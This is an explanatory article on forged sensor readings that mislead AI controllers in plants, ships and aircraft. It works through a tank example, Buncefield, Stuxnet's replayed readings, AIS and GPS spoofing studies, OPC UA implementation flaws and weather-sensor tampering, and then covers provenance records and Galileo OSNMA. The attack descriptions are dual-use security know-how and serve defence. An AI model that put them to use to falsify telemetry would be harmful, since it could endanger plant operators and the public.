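# Forged sensor data in AI decision systems: provenance, cross-source checks and detection delay

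## What is forged sensor data, and how does it reach an AI system that acts on it?

Forged sensor data consists of reported measurements that an adversary has made false. The adversary may invent a value, alter a genuine one, replay an old one as if it were current, or interfere with the instrument so that it produces a false one. These forged readings may come from a pressure gauge, an electricity meter or a server's log.

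Power grids, waterworks, factories and data centres all rely on telemetry, the measurements and logs that equipment and software send to whatever monitors them. An AI system that receives telemetry may forecast a breakdown, recommend a step to an operator or issue a command itself. Actuation is the point at which a decision takes physical or operational effect, such as when a valve opens or a server restarts. A forged reading does its damage at this point, and an adversary can cause that damage without breaking into the AI system. For example, software that works as designed can still flood a building if it receives a false water level.

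Defenders can check where a reading came from using its provenance, the record of which device produced it, when, and what happened to it afterwards. They can also check whether the reading fits with everything else they know. Redundancy helps here because it gives them more than one way to learn the same quantity, either from a second sensor or from a physical law that relates it to other sensors' readings.

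### A tank that overflows in 20 minutes

An example is a water tank with a floor area of 10 square metres, which is filled to 2.00 m and overflows at 3.00 m. It has a level sensor and flow meters on the inlet and outlet, and an AI controller sets the inlet pump. The level rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the floor area. If inflow exceeds outflow by 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the level rises 0.05 m a minute and the tank overflows after 20 minutes.

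Suppose an adversary freezes the reported level at 2.00 m. A controller that relies only on this reading has no reason to slow the pump. After ten minutes the water is at 2.50 m, and after twenty it overflows, but the reported level is still 2.00 m. That value doesn't look wrong on its own, because it has the right format, is in the normal range, and was correct when the freeze began.

The rise still shows in the readings from the two flow meters, which after four minutes imply a level of 2.20 m, while the level sensor reports 2.00 m. The 0.20 m gap is a residual, the difference between a reported value and the value that other sources or a model predict. Larger plants make the same comparison across hundreds of instruments through state estimation, which computes the most likely condition of a system from many noisy measurements. The comparison works only if the sources fail independently.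 If all three instruments on the tank report through one box and the adversary controls it, the result is a common-mode failure, in which one cause corrupts several sources that the designers had assumed to be independent. Detection delay, the time from the first forged reading to the alarm, must also be far enough below 20 minutes here to leave time to stop the pump.

Something very close to this happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, though no attacker or AI was involved. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, a tank was filling with petrol overnight when its gauge stuck at 03:05. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, records that the gauge showed a steady two-thirds full while fuel kept arriving at the same rate. The tank's three gauge alarms, set at different heights, all depended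 on the stuck reading, so none could sound. A separate high-level switch should have shut off the inflow automatically, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, two hours and 32 minutes after the gauge stuck.

### The path from the water to the pump

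The level reading passes through many hands before it moves the pump, and an adversary can falsify it at each stage.

Sensor data starts as a physical quantity, which an adversary can change at the spot where the sensor sits. The sensor then correctly measures the conditions there, but they no longer represent the process being monitored. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) gives the example of heating a temperature sensor with an open flame.

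Next the sensor turns the quantity into a voltage or another electrical property, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the voltage into a number. The hardware for both steps can respond to signals it was not designed to measure. Sound at the right pitch can make a motion sensor resonate, and the wiring between sensor and converter can act as an antenna. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) explains that the converter combines the stray signal and the true sensor output into a single number. The converter's amplifiers and protective diodes do not respond in strict proportion to their input, so a rapid oscillation that should average out to zero can leave a steady offset, which looks the same as a different water level. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted in 2019 that researchers had openly carried out such attacks only in laboratories, which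 is a reason not to treat them as the most likely way to attack an ordinary plant.

From there the reading is digital, and there are more ways to forge it. Bhattacharjee and Das's *Building a Unified Data Falsification Threat Landscape for IoT/CPS Applications* describes the route for smart electricity meters. Many meters report to a neighbourhood gateway, which forwards their data to a larger gateway and then to a cloud controller. The controller sends its decisions back to switches at the customer's premises. Someone with physical access can tamper with a device's firmware, the built-in software that interprets the electrical signal. Insiders can do this too, or can give others their access, knowingly or after a phishing email. A gateway handles data from many devices, so an attacker who compromises one can change many streams at once. Counting how many sensors an adversary has the resources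 to attack one by one therefore understates the danger.

An adversary in the right position on the network can alter messages, insert new ones or carry out a replay, which means sending genuine old readings as if they were current. The readings then pass from the network to a database, which industrial operators call a historian. An intruder who can write to the historian can change the inputs of a model that reads from it without going near the tank. A value can also be changed on the computer that runs the model, after it has passed every earlier check. *A Hybrid Deep Autoencoders and Random Forest Framework for False Data Injection* (Albarrak, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes, a manipulated sensor or a compromised host, and adds that attackers usually keep their values within the normal range in both cases.

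The last stage is the actuator, in this case the pump. It receives a command and reports its speed back, and that report is telemetry too. Interference can also affect the command itself, so that the pump doesn't do what a correct decision called for.

The AI's position in the system determines how much of this path matters. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other national agencies, arranges industrial systems in levels, from sensors and actuators at the bottom through local controllers, supervisory systems and historians to business networks at the top. Small pre-trained models already run inside some local controllers. Other models analyse supervisory data or predict maintenance needs from the historian, and large language models mostly work at the business level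 on exported data. A model in head office is exposed to every weak point below it, while one inside the tank's own controller is exposed to a bad sensor or converter but may never use data from the gateway or the historian.

False data injection means altering measurements so that the computed state of a system is wrong, often while the residuals stay normal. Bhattacharjee and Das write its simplest forms as the true value plus or minus a chosen error at each moment. For the frozen tank reading, the subtracted error grows from zero at the start to 0.05 m after one minute and 1 m when the tank overflows. The adversary doesn't have to calculate these errors, because holding the reading constant produces them.

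### Unchanged, from the right device, and still false

People who call a reading "secure" may mean any of three properties. Integrity means that nobody has changed the reading since it was sent. Authenticity means that the reading came from the device named as its source. Truth means that the reading describes the world correctly. A reading can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if the water in the tank really stands at 2.40 m, a forged reading of 2.40 m is true.

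| What happens | Integrity | Authenticity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor sends 2.40 m and the controller receives 2.40 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder on the network changes 2.40 m to 2.00 m | No | The sensor sent a message, but with another value | No |
| Another computer sends 2.00 m under the sensor's name | Yes | No | No |
| Interference shifts the voltage before the converter, and the sensor sends 2.00 m | Yes | Yes | No |
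| The sensor sticks, through a fault, at 2.00 m | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another computer sends 2.40 m under the sensor's name | Yes | No | Yes |

Cryptography addresses integrity and authenticity. A digital signature lets the receiver confirm that a message is the one that the holder of a particular secret key signed. This is one kind of protocol check, which tests a message's form, session or sender rather than the truth of its content. Attestation supplies cryptographic evidence that a device has the hardware and software it is supposed to have. Neither method checks a reading against the physical quantity being measured. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital interfaces, but that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself, or the analog link between sensor and microcontroller. Putting sensor, converter and processor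 on one chip does not remove the problem, since acoustic attacks have worked on motion sensors built that way. *Sensor Security* (2022) explains that a sensor cannot tell a legitimate analog input from a fake one, and that the controller, which cannot authenticate the signal, has to trust it.

Signatures are still useful because they block the routes in the second, third and sixth rows of the table, including the ones an adversary can use from a distance and at scale. But a valid signature does not show that the reported water level is correct.

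Research on data quality makes a similar division. In *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) reviewed 27 studies and sorted the concerns they found into source quality (origin, provenance, sensor condition and handling) and content quality (whether the values suit the task). The two overlap, because a degrading sensor is a source problem that later produces inaccurate content. Gopinath et al. define data trustworthiness as the extent to which verifiable evidence justifies relying on data for a particular task, in a particular context and at a particular time. Under this definition, a ten-minute-old reading of the tank's level may be fine for a monthly water bill and useless for deciding whether to stop the pump.

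### How forged readings differ from poisoning and adversarial examples

Security research on machine learning has concentrated on attacks that exploit how models learn. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, separates these attacks by stage. In poisoning, the adversary inserts or changes data during training, or interferes with the model's parameters, so that the model learns the wrong thing. Evasion happens after deployment, when the adversary slightly modifies an input to produce an adversarial example, which closely resembles the original but changes the model's output. A familiar example is a stop sign altered so that a vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign.

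A forged reading need not involve either. A poisoned controller could receive a correct level reading of 2.80 m and still keep the pump running, because it had learned the wrong response. An adversarial example of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign to any driver, but the model misclassifies it. When the level reading is frozen at 2.00 m, the controller makes neither error. It responds correctly to a reading that indicates a metre to spare. A better-trained model given only that number would do no better, so the defence has to come from other information about the tank rather than from training against small perturbations. Vassilev and colleagues leave to other taxonomies any attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including those on the platforms where AI runs, and much sensor forgery is of this kind.

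Forging sensor data can overlap with evasion and poisoning attacks on a model. Many plants use a trained model to spot suspicious readings, and an adversary who shapes forged values to lower that model's anomaly score is carrying out evasion against the detector, even though the controller behind it is only receiving false input. Forged readings are also stored in the plant's data historian, and if engineers later retrain on those records, the readings become poisoned training data. Gopinath and colleagues similarly warn, based on the studies they reviewed, that problems with data sources and handling may become part of the baseline that a model learns as normal, and are then hard to detect while the system runs.

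### What changes when an AI system makes the decision

Automatic equipment acted on false readings long before AI. A float switch with a stuck float, for example, will overfill a tank. But the switch only controls the pump, and people still have to notice that the pump has run for an hour while the level has not moved. When an organisation uses an AI controller, it tends to hand over that monitoring as well.

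CISA and its partner agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise limiting active control without a human in the loop. Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) cite a protective relay on a power grid that works in cycles of 4 milliseconds, which rules out any check in that loop that must first gather 15 to 20 seconds of signal. They also argue that generative models can now produce new readings that are physically consistent with one another, whereas older attacks had to replay recordings. If they are right, operators are less likely to notice that a forged value looks odd.

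Having a person oversee the AI helps only if that person knows something the AI does not. The nine agencies warn that reliance on AI erodes operators' attention and manual skills, and that operators can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it. An operator who approves the pump setting while looking at the same frozen 2.00 m reading adds delay but little protection. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses. At Buncefield, where no AI was involved, the control room routinely relied on alarms, so the supervisor had no warning when the alarms could not sound. Tanker drivers and passers-by saw the vapour cloud and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, 24 minutes after the tank began to overflow, and the cloud exploded almost immediately.

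## Why does forged data pass protocol checks?

Before the tank's controller uses a level reading, its software runs protocol checks, which compare the message with rules or earlier messages. A forged reading passes if the adversary follows the rules, and most of them are public.

### What each check guarantees

Suppose the level sensor sends four numbers: its device number (7), the message's place in the sequence (412), the level in centimetres (240) and a checksum.

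A format check confirms that every field is present, in the right order and of the right type. It catches messages that broke off halfway or have letters where a numeric reading should be. Standards bodies and manufacturers publish these formats so that equipment from different makers can work together, and an adversary can look them up too.

A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the rest of the message and the receiver recalculates to detect errors. In a toy version, the sender adds three numbers and uses the remainder after dividing by 97 as the checksum. If the numbers include 240 and add up to 659, the checksum is 77. If electrical noise turns 240 into 200, the receiver gets 37 instead of 77 and discards the message. But an adversary who changes 240 to 200 can also change 77 to 37. Real checksums use better arithmetic and catch nearly all accidental errors, but they involve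 no secret, so an adversary can recalculate them too.

Sequence numbers let a receiver detect lost, repeated and out-of-order messages. An adversary who alters message 412 in transit can leave its number unchanged, so the sequence check still passes. An adversary who can only listen and transmit can send a false message 412 before the real one arrives, and the receiver may then discard the real one as a duplicate. An adversary can also send an old reading under a new number, unless cryptography binds each reading to its number.

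A range check on this tank would accept any level from 0 to 300 cm, so it accepts 200. Engineers can add a limit on how fast the level may change, but a frozen reading doesn't change, so it passes that check too. Tighter limits can also reject true readings. A maximum of 250 cm, for example, would discard them just as the tank approached overflow.

An encrypted session prevents outsiders from reading the traffic, and modern protocols also detect changes made in transit. This protection applies only between the two ends of the session. A session between a gateway and the controller doesn't protect data on the wire from sensor to gateway or in the gateway's memory. Encryption alone also doesn't establish who is at the other end, so a controller can have an encrypted session with an impostor.

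Sender authentication guards against impostors by adding to each message a signature or similar code that depends on a secret key. The adversary who replaced 77 with 37 could not calculate a matching code without the key. If the code covers the sequence number as well as the level, and the receiver always verifies it, most forgeries on the network fail. But anyone who controls the device that holds the key can still send a false value with a valid code, and so can the device itself if something causes its sensor to misread.

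### Protocols with no sender authentication

Many widely used protocols omit that last check. Modicon introduced Modbus in 1979 for its industrial controllers, and plants worldwide still use it. A Modbus request contains a device address, a function such as "read" or "write", and the numbers of the memory locations. The reply contains the values. On a serial cable, each message ends with a checksum. In the version for modern networks, the reply must repeat the request's transaction number. Classic Modbus has no field for a signature, so a computer in the right place on the network can answer for the tank's level sensor, and the controller can't detect the substitution from the reply. This design was reasonable for a cable inside a locked building, but operators later connected the same equipment to much larger networks. A newer version adds encryption and certificates, but a plant needs equipment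 that can run it.

Ships and aircraft broadcast their positions openly so that any vessel nearby can read them without prior arrangement. The maritime system, AIS, is required on ships above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. Each message gives an identity number, speed, course and a position that normally comes from GPS. Nothing in the message proves that the position is true or that the identity number belongs to the sender.

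Some ship operators falsify their own position broadcasts. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes the tanker *Hyperion*, which the US, the EU and the UK sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. Its AIS record put it at several points inland near Vladivostok, while other ships in the same corridor reported normal positions. The researchers found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably falsified their own broadcasts, depending on how strictly they counted. Switching the transmitter off would be simpler, but insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. People at the port can see where the tanker is, but the false position deceives distant regulators, commodity trackers and monitoring software, which may have only the broadcast to go on.

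The aircraft system, ADS-B, has the same weakness. An airliner transmits its position about twice a second, and each message includes a 24-bit checksum that catches radio errors. The messages are not signed, so a receiver on the ground cannot tell from the message alone whether an aircraft sent it.

### Authentication that exists but does not work

OPC UA, a newer industrial protocol, includes signatures, encryption and certificates. Germany's federal office for information security analysed the standard and found no systematic errors in it. However, Erba, Müller and Tippenhauer (2021), in *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol*, examined 48 products and software libraries that implement the standard and found security problems in 38. Of those 38, seven did not support the protocol's security features at all. The other 31 supported some of them, but relied on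 incomplete libraries and came with misleading instructions.

Many of the problems concerned trust between devices that had never communicated before. An OPC UA server offers a list of connection types with no security, signatures only, or both signatures and encryption. The client picks one, and for a secure connection the two sides exchange certificates, which are files that tie a name to a public key. Websites get certificates from authorities that browsers already trust, but industrial plants have no such public system. A device often issues its own certificate, which proves only that it holds the matching secret key. Each program therefore needs a list of trusted certificates and must refuse any that aren't on it. Someone has to fill that list by hand or through a central server.

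If the software doesn't refuse untrusted keys, an impostor can offer the tank's controller a signed and encrypted session and use it to report a level of 2.00 m. The signature verifies because the controller checks it against the impostor's own key. A password doesn't help, because the controller encrypts it with the impostor's public key and the impostor can decrypt it. Erba and colleagues built working versions of these attacks and showed that an attacker accepted by both client and server could sit between them, change sensor values and commands, and keep operators from noticing.

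The researchers assumed that the operator had followed the manual and allowed only secure connection types, as the German office recommends, so choosing the right setting was not enough to prevent the problems they found. All 16 libraries had at least one problem. The evidence is stronger for these libraries, which the researchers attacked directly, than for the proprietary products, which they judged from user manuals. The survey is also five years old, and its findings have led to at least one repair. In an earlier internet scan that the paper cites, 92% of the installed OPC UA servers reached had problems with their security configuration.

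### A valid signature from a compromised device

Even a perfect trust list only identifies the device that signed a reading. Suppose the tank's gateway collects the level reading, signs it and forwards it to the controller. Malicious software on the gateway can change 2.40 m to 2.00 m before signing, so the controller receives a false value with a genuine signature. Manufacturers can store the signing key in a separate chip that never releases it. This stops an intruder from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but the chip will still sign whatever the gateway's software passes to it.

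Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage behind false readings, also forged data inside a legitimate device, although the controllers it attacked did not sign their data. Researchers discovered the malware in 2010, after it had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes one version, which ran on the Siemens controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. It intercepted the sensor inputs before they reached the plant's own control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The plant's program kept running on the recorded values, and the operators' screens showed nothing unusual.

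Recorded readings are more convincing than a frozen number because they fluctuate slightly, as operators expect from a real pressure sensor. Signatures from the controller would not have exposed the forgery, because the code had replaced the readings before they reached the control program or anything after it.

Stuxnet also passed a signature check when it installed itself on Windows computers. Its drivers carried valid signatures made with the signing keys of two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The attackers had obtained those keys, probably by theft. Windows correctly identified the keys, but the companies had not signed the drivers.

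### Satellite navigation at sea and in the air

Most documented cases in which an adversary deceives the sensor itself involve satellite navigation. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Those signals are faint at the Earth's surface, and the older civil ones carry no authentication, although Europe's Galileo system now offers it. A nearby transmitter can therefore override them with stronger imitations, which is known as spoofing. When a ship's receiver is spoofed, it calculates a false position, the ship's navigation system uses it, and the AIS transponder broadcasts it in a correctly formed message. Jamming is easier to notice because the receiver loses its position altogether.

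Raymaker and colleagues used those broadcasts to measure spoofing worldwide, analysing AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. For each vessel, they predicted the next position with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, assuming the ship would hold its speed and heading. A ship at 15 knots covers about 1.4 km in three minutes. If its next report puts it 12 km away, the residual, or distance between the predicted and reported positions, is more than 10 km. They flagged residuals above 5 km, speeds above 60 knots and positions on land, and counted an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a half-hour window were implausible.

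A single ship that reports impossible movements may have a faulty transmitter or a dishonest operator, so the researchers next looked for places where many ships reported such movements together. For each episode, they drew a line from the ship's last plausible position beforehand to its first plausible position afterward. They searched for clusters where lines from different ships crossed, and discarded ships whose errors never coincided with another ship's.

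The first step produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. The second step produced 31 persistent zones, which the researchers graded by the strength of the evidence for spoofing.

| Grade | Zones | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asian seas | A distinctive pattern, plus outside reports or a match with known events |
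| Newly identified | 9 | North Sea and Baltic, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea | A distinctive pattern only |
| Suggestive | 9 | Inland rivers in China and Russia, Atlantic and Adriatic | Shared errors with a less distinctive pattern |

The patterns in the first group are hard to explain as ordinary faults. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, sometimes for days. Off Gaza, dozens of vessels appeared to jump to the same small area beside Queen Alia airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. Any crew would recognise an airport as a false position, so the researchers suspect that the ships were caught in interference meant for drones or missiles. The method also detected spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war brought widespread GPS interference to the Persian Gulf. To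 check for false alarms, the researchers ran it on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged less than 0.1% of vessels at the median port and no more than 1% at any port.

The second group deserves more caution because two of its zones, both in the North Sea and Baltic group, show irregular movement, which the paper describes as the hardest pattern to distinguish from harmless errors. The vessel counts also depend heavily on the threshold. In the Gulf of Mexico, where ships' positions jumped in step along north–south and east–west lines on 31 December 2024, the strict count is 13 vessels and the loose one is 1,196. The researchers found the same event in public US data, so a fault in their commercial feed is unlikely. They could not confirm the cause, locate a transmitter or identify who ran it, because AIS records the position a receiver calculated and not the radio signal it received.

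The study also misses gradual spoofing, which would be the hardest kind for a crew to notice. If a false signal moved a ship's reported position off its true course by 100 m a minute, the error would reach 6 km after an hour. The filter would adjust to each small shift, so no single residual would come near 5 km.

### What is known about the *MSC Antonia*

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. The evidence for false position data is much stronger than the evidence for what caused the grounding, which news reports often attribute to spoofing.

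The position data were clearly wrong. The ship's AIS track contains large jumps and at one point places it some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The day before, the British maritime warning service UKMTO said that several ships in the Red Sea had reported GPS interference lasting hours, as gCaptain noted. Raymaker and colleagues add a striking match. On 21 January 2025 the bulk carrier *Charmous* appeared to jump onto a straight line running out from Port Sudan, and at least 11 other vessels nearby shifted in the same way at overlapping times. The false tracks in this area followed the same latitude as the *Antonia*'s, to the fifth decimal place, which is a distance of about one metre. The researchers suggest that one source was operating on both occasions. (They put the two events five months apart, but the dates are less than four months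 apart.)

The cause of the grounding is less certain. The attributions to spoofing came mainly from companies that sell ship-tracking data, including Windward and Pole Star Global. When Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed these attributions, and nobody had established where the interference came from. Raymaker and colleagues rely on earlier reports for the cause. AIS data can show that the ship broadcast a false position, but not what the officers saw on radar or out of the window, or whether they were steering by GPS at the time.

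Vendors' figures on the wider problem need similar care. According to *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025), Windward reported that the average jump in ships' positions rose from 600 km in the last quarter of 2024 to 6,300 km in the first quarter of 2025. Inside GNSS, however, gives 6,300 km as the figure for the largest jumps, not the average. Either way, a longer jump is not necessarily more dangerous, because a crew will notice if their ship seems to have moved to another continent but may well miss an error of 2 km near a reef.

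Aircraft receivers accept the same false signals. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated in September 2024 that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day, up from about 300 at the start of that year. Crews cruising at high altitude reported urgent warnings to pull up. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map, so a false position can trigger a warning about a mountain that is nowhere near the aircraft.

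### Tampering with weather instruments

Someone with physical access to a sensor can falsify its readings without a transmitter. Drovers' *Ranchers Face Prison Time, Millions in Fines for Tampering with Rain Gauges* reports that two Colorado ranchers pleaded guilty to tampering with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. The gauges belonged to NOAA, the US agency that runs the weather service. US federal crop insurance pays farmers when less rain falls than usual, so a gauge that recorded too little rain could produce a payout. The two men were sentenced to prison and agreed to pay more than $6.5 million, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado.

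Tampering is suspected but not proven in a more recent case in France. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the daily high in Paris. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, that station recorded sudden spikes to about 22°C. Bettors won about $14,000 on the first and $20,000 on the second, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on 15 April the temperature had already begun its evening fall when it rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

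A temperature of 22°C is normal for Paris in April, so a range check would have passed it. Humidity at the station fell sharply at the same time, but that doesn't show whether the heat came from the weather or from an appliance. In either case, relative humidity drops by about a quarter when air warms from 16.9 to 21.9°C without gaining or losing water. Readings from other stations are better evidence, since they showed no such rise on 6 April, according to Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). Clubic also reported that the station stood beside a public road, behind a fence one metre high, with no camera trained on it.

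Members of a French amateur weather association noticed the spikes and alerted Météo-France, the national weather service, which filed a police complaint. The agency told DL News it had acted on the data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". The popular theory that someone used a hairdryer remains unconfirmed. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation on 4 May, according to Clubic's *Polymarket bloqué en France* (2026). By then, Polymarket had moved its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget airport, where they still depended on a single source.

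## What can a provenance record prove, and what does a missing one tell?

If the weather station at Charles de Gaulle had signed its readings, investigators could have checked whether the 21.9°C figure came from that station. They would still have had to find out what warmed the sensor. A provenance record rules out some explanations for a suspicious reading but leaves others open, so its value depends on what information it contains.

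### Building a record for the tank's level sensor

The provenance record begins before the first reading. Engineers fit the tank with a level sensor containing a protected chip, which generates a secret key and never releases it. The chip also produces the matching public key, which the operator registers as belonging to device 7 on this tank. Every later check relies on this registration, so if someone registers an impostor's key by mistake, the impostor's readings will pass.

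For each reading, the sensor builds a message with its device number, the level, the unit, the time and a counter that goes up by one. It then computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the message changes, and the chip signs the hash. The controller checks the signature with the public key.

The counter and the time protect against different forgeries. Because the signature covers the counter, an adversary can't renumber an old reading or hide a deleted one. But an adversary who holds every message for ten minutes and delivers them in order leaves no gap in the count. The filling tank's controller would receive a reading of 2.00 m when the water had reached 2.50 m. The signed time exposes this delay, as long as the adversary can't change the clocks.

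Attestation adds evidence about the device's firmware. When the sensor starts, a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture computes a hash of the firmware, and the chip stores the hash. The operator's server later sends the sensor a new random number. The chip signs the stored hash together with that number, so an intruder who tampers with the sensor cannot reuse an earlier answer. The server then compares the hash with those of approved firmware versions.

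Checking a hash of the firmware taken at start-up exposes a sensor that started with altered firmware. The check is weaker against an intruder who exploits a bug in the approved version while it runs, because the start-up hash stays the same. The hash also stays the same if a float sticks or someone interferes with the voltage before it reaches the converter.

### Why averaging breaks a signature

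Readings rarely reach an AI system exactly as the sensor sent them. Suppose the tank's gateway receives six signed readings in a minute (2.38, 2.39, 2.40, 2.40, 2.41 and 2.42 m) and forwards their mean, 2.40 m. The sensor never signed the mean, so none of the six signatures is valid for the new message. Converting 2.40 m to 240 cm also invalidates a signature, because a signature covers the exact characters of a message, not its meaning. Resampling changes the data more, because it estimates the level at moments when the sensor took no measurement. In each case, the signature check fails just as it would after tampering.

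The solution is to keep the original messages and add a new entry for each step. The gateway lists the hashes of the six readings, the operation, the software version and the result, and signs the entry with its own key. Anyone who has the originals can then check the six signatures and recalculate the mean. A compromised gateway could average only the three lowest readings, all correctly signed, but gaps in the counters would reveal the omission. If the plant deletes the originals to save space, nobody can repeat the calculation, and the mean is only as reliable as the gateway.

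PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a standard vocabulary for these lineage records. It describes a history as a set of linked entities (pieces of data), activities and agents. Here the readings and their mean are entities, the averaging is an activity and the gateway is an agent. Software can follow the links from a number in a training set back to the sensor that measured it.

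PROV describes a history without securing it, so an intruder who can write to the record can invent a false but consistent history. Operators therefore need to sign the entries and keep them in a ledger where each entry contains the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of hashes. Someone outside the plant should also hold a copy of the latest hash, because an intruder who controlled both the ledger and the signing keys could otherwise rebuild the whole chain undetected.

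*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat for documenting AI systems, would also include the people and systems involved at each stage, the data-cleaning scripts and the sensor's calibration data. Calibration matters because a sensor that has drifted by 20 cm will report wrong levels with valid signatures. According to the proposal, work on a standard for such records was still unfinished.

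For images and video, an industry coalition called C2PA has standardised a signed manifest, better known as Content Credentials. The manifest lists facts about the file, such as the camera that took the picture and the edits made since, and a hash ties it to the content. An editing program that crops the picture writes a new manifest and includes the old one as an ingredient. A plant could use this for a camera pointed at a gauge, but the design suits media files better than a stream of small numeric readings. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other US and allied agencies, cautions that these credentials alone do not establish whether content is true.

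### Galileo's authenticated navigation messages

Europe's Galileo satellites now provide a provenance check called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which anyone with a suitable receiver can use. It became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (the device that records driving time) with OSNMA built in, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Many existing receivers need only new software to use OSNMA. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that in outdoor trials in Norway, receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine navigation messages from altered ones.

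OSNMA authenticates the navigation message, which gives each satellite's orbit and clock corrections. It does not authenticate the signal's arrival time, which a receiver also needs to work out its distance from the satellite and so its own position.

A Galileo satellite can send only 40 bits of authentication data every two seconds, according to *Galileo OSNMA*, a European Commission presentation (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025). A digital signature of the type Galileo uses is 512 bits long and would fill that channel for about 26 seconds. OSNMA therefore relies mainly on 40-bit tags, which are short codes calculated from the message and a secret key. An adversary guessing at random would have about one chance in a trillion of hitting the right tag.

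When tags are made with a secret key, every receiver needs that key to check them, so anyone who extracts it from one receiver could forge tags for all the others. OSNMA avoids this problem by disclosing each key 30 seconds after the satellites send the message and its tag. The receiver stores the message until the key arrives, then checks the tag.

The receiver must also confirm that the disclosed key is genuine. Galileo's operators generate the keys in advance by hashing a random number repeatedly, and they release the results in reverse order. Hashing a newly released key therefore gives the previous one, but nobody can reverse the hash to find the next one. An ordinary digital signature protects the key at the start of the chain.

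Once the key is disclosed, anyone can use it to make a valid tag for a false message, so the receiver has to know that a message arrived before its key became public. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (Anderson, Lo and Walter, 2024) concludes that the receiver needs an onboard clock that does not depend on satellite signals, and provides checks for when that clock is safe to use. The protection fails if an adversary can tamper with the clock. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) confirms this on four receivers, which authenticated false positions.

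Receivers with less accurate clocks can use slower tags, whose keys arrive after 330 seconds. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) estimates how long a well-designed receiver needs to get its first position from authenticated data. These estimates should hold in 95% of cases.

| What the receiver has at the start | Standard tags | Slower tags |
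|---|---|---|
| Public key and a verified key from the chain | 130 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Public key only | 300 seconds | 520 seconds |
| Neither | Up to 6 hours | Up to 6 hours |

The six-hour wait occurs because the satellites broadcast the public key only once every six hours, but a receiver with an internet connection can download it instead. After start-up, the service aims to supply fresh authentication data for at least four satellites, the minimum for a position, in 95% of 30-second periods. A ship at 15 knots covers about 230 m in 30 seconds, which matters much more in a narrow channel than in open water.

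The distances to the satellites remain unprotected. Radio waves travel 300 m in a millionth of a second, so a tiny change in a signal's arrival time can shift the calculated position while the message and its tag stay valid. A clock check that works in tens of seconds can't detect such a small change. Fernandez-Hernandez warns that a position calculated from authentic data can still be spoofed, although he says OSNMA makes spoofing much harder when receivers combine it with other checks.

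ESA describes OSNMA as critical where safety is a priority, and gives transport as an example. The European Union's terms are stricter, and are the better guide to what a controller should rely on. They allow only uses that cannot endanger people, unless certified or legally approved systems complement OSNMA.

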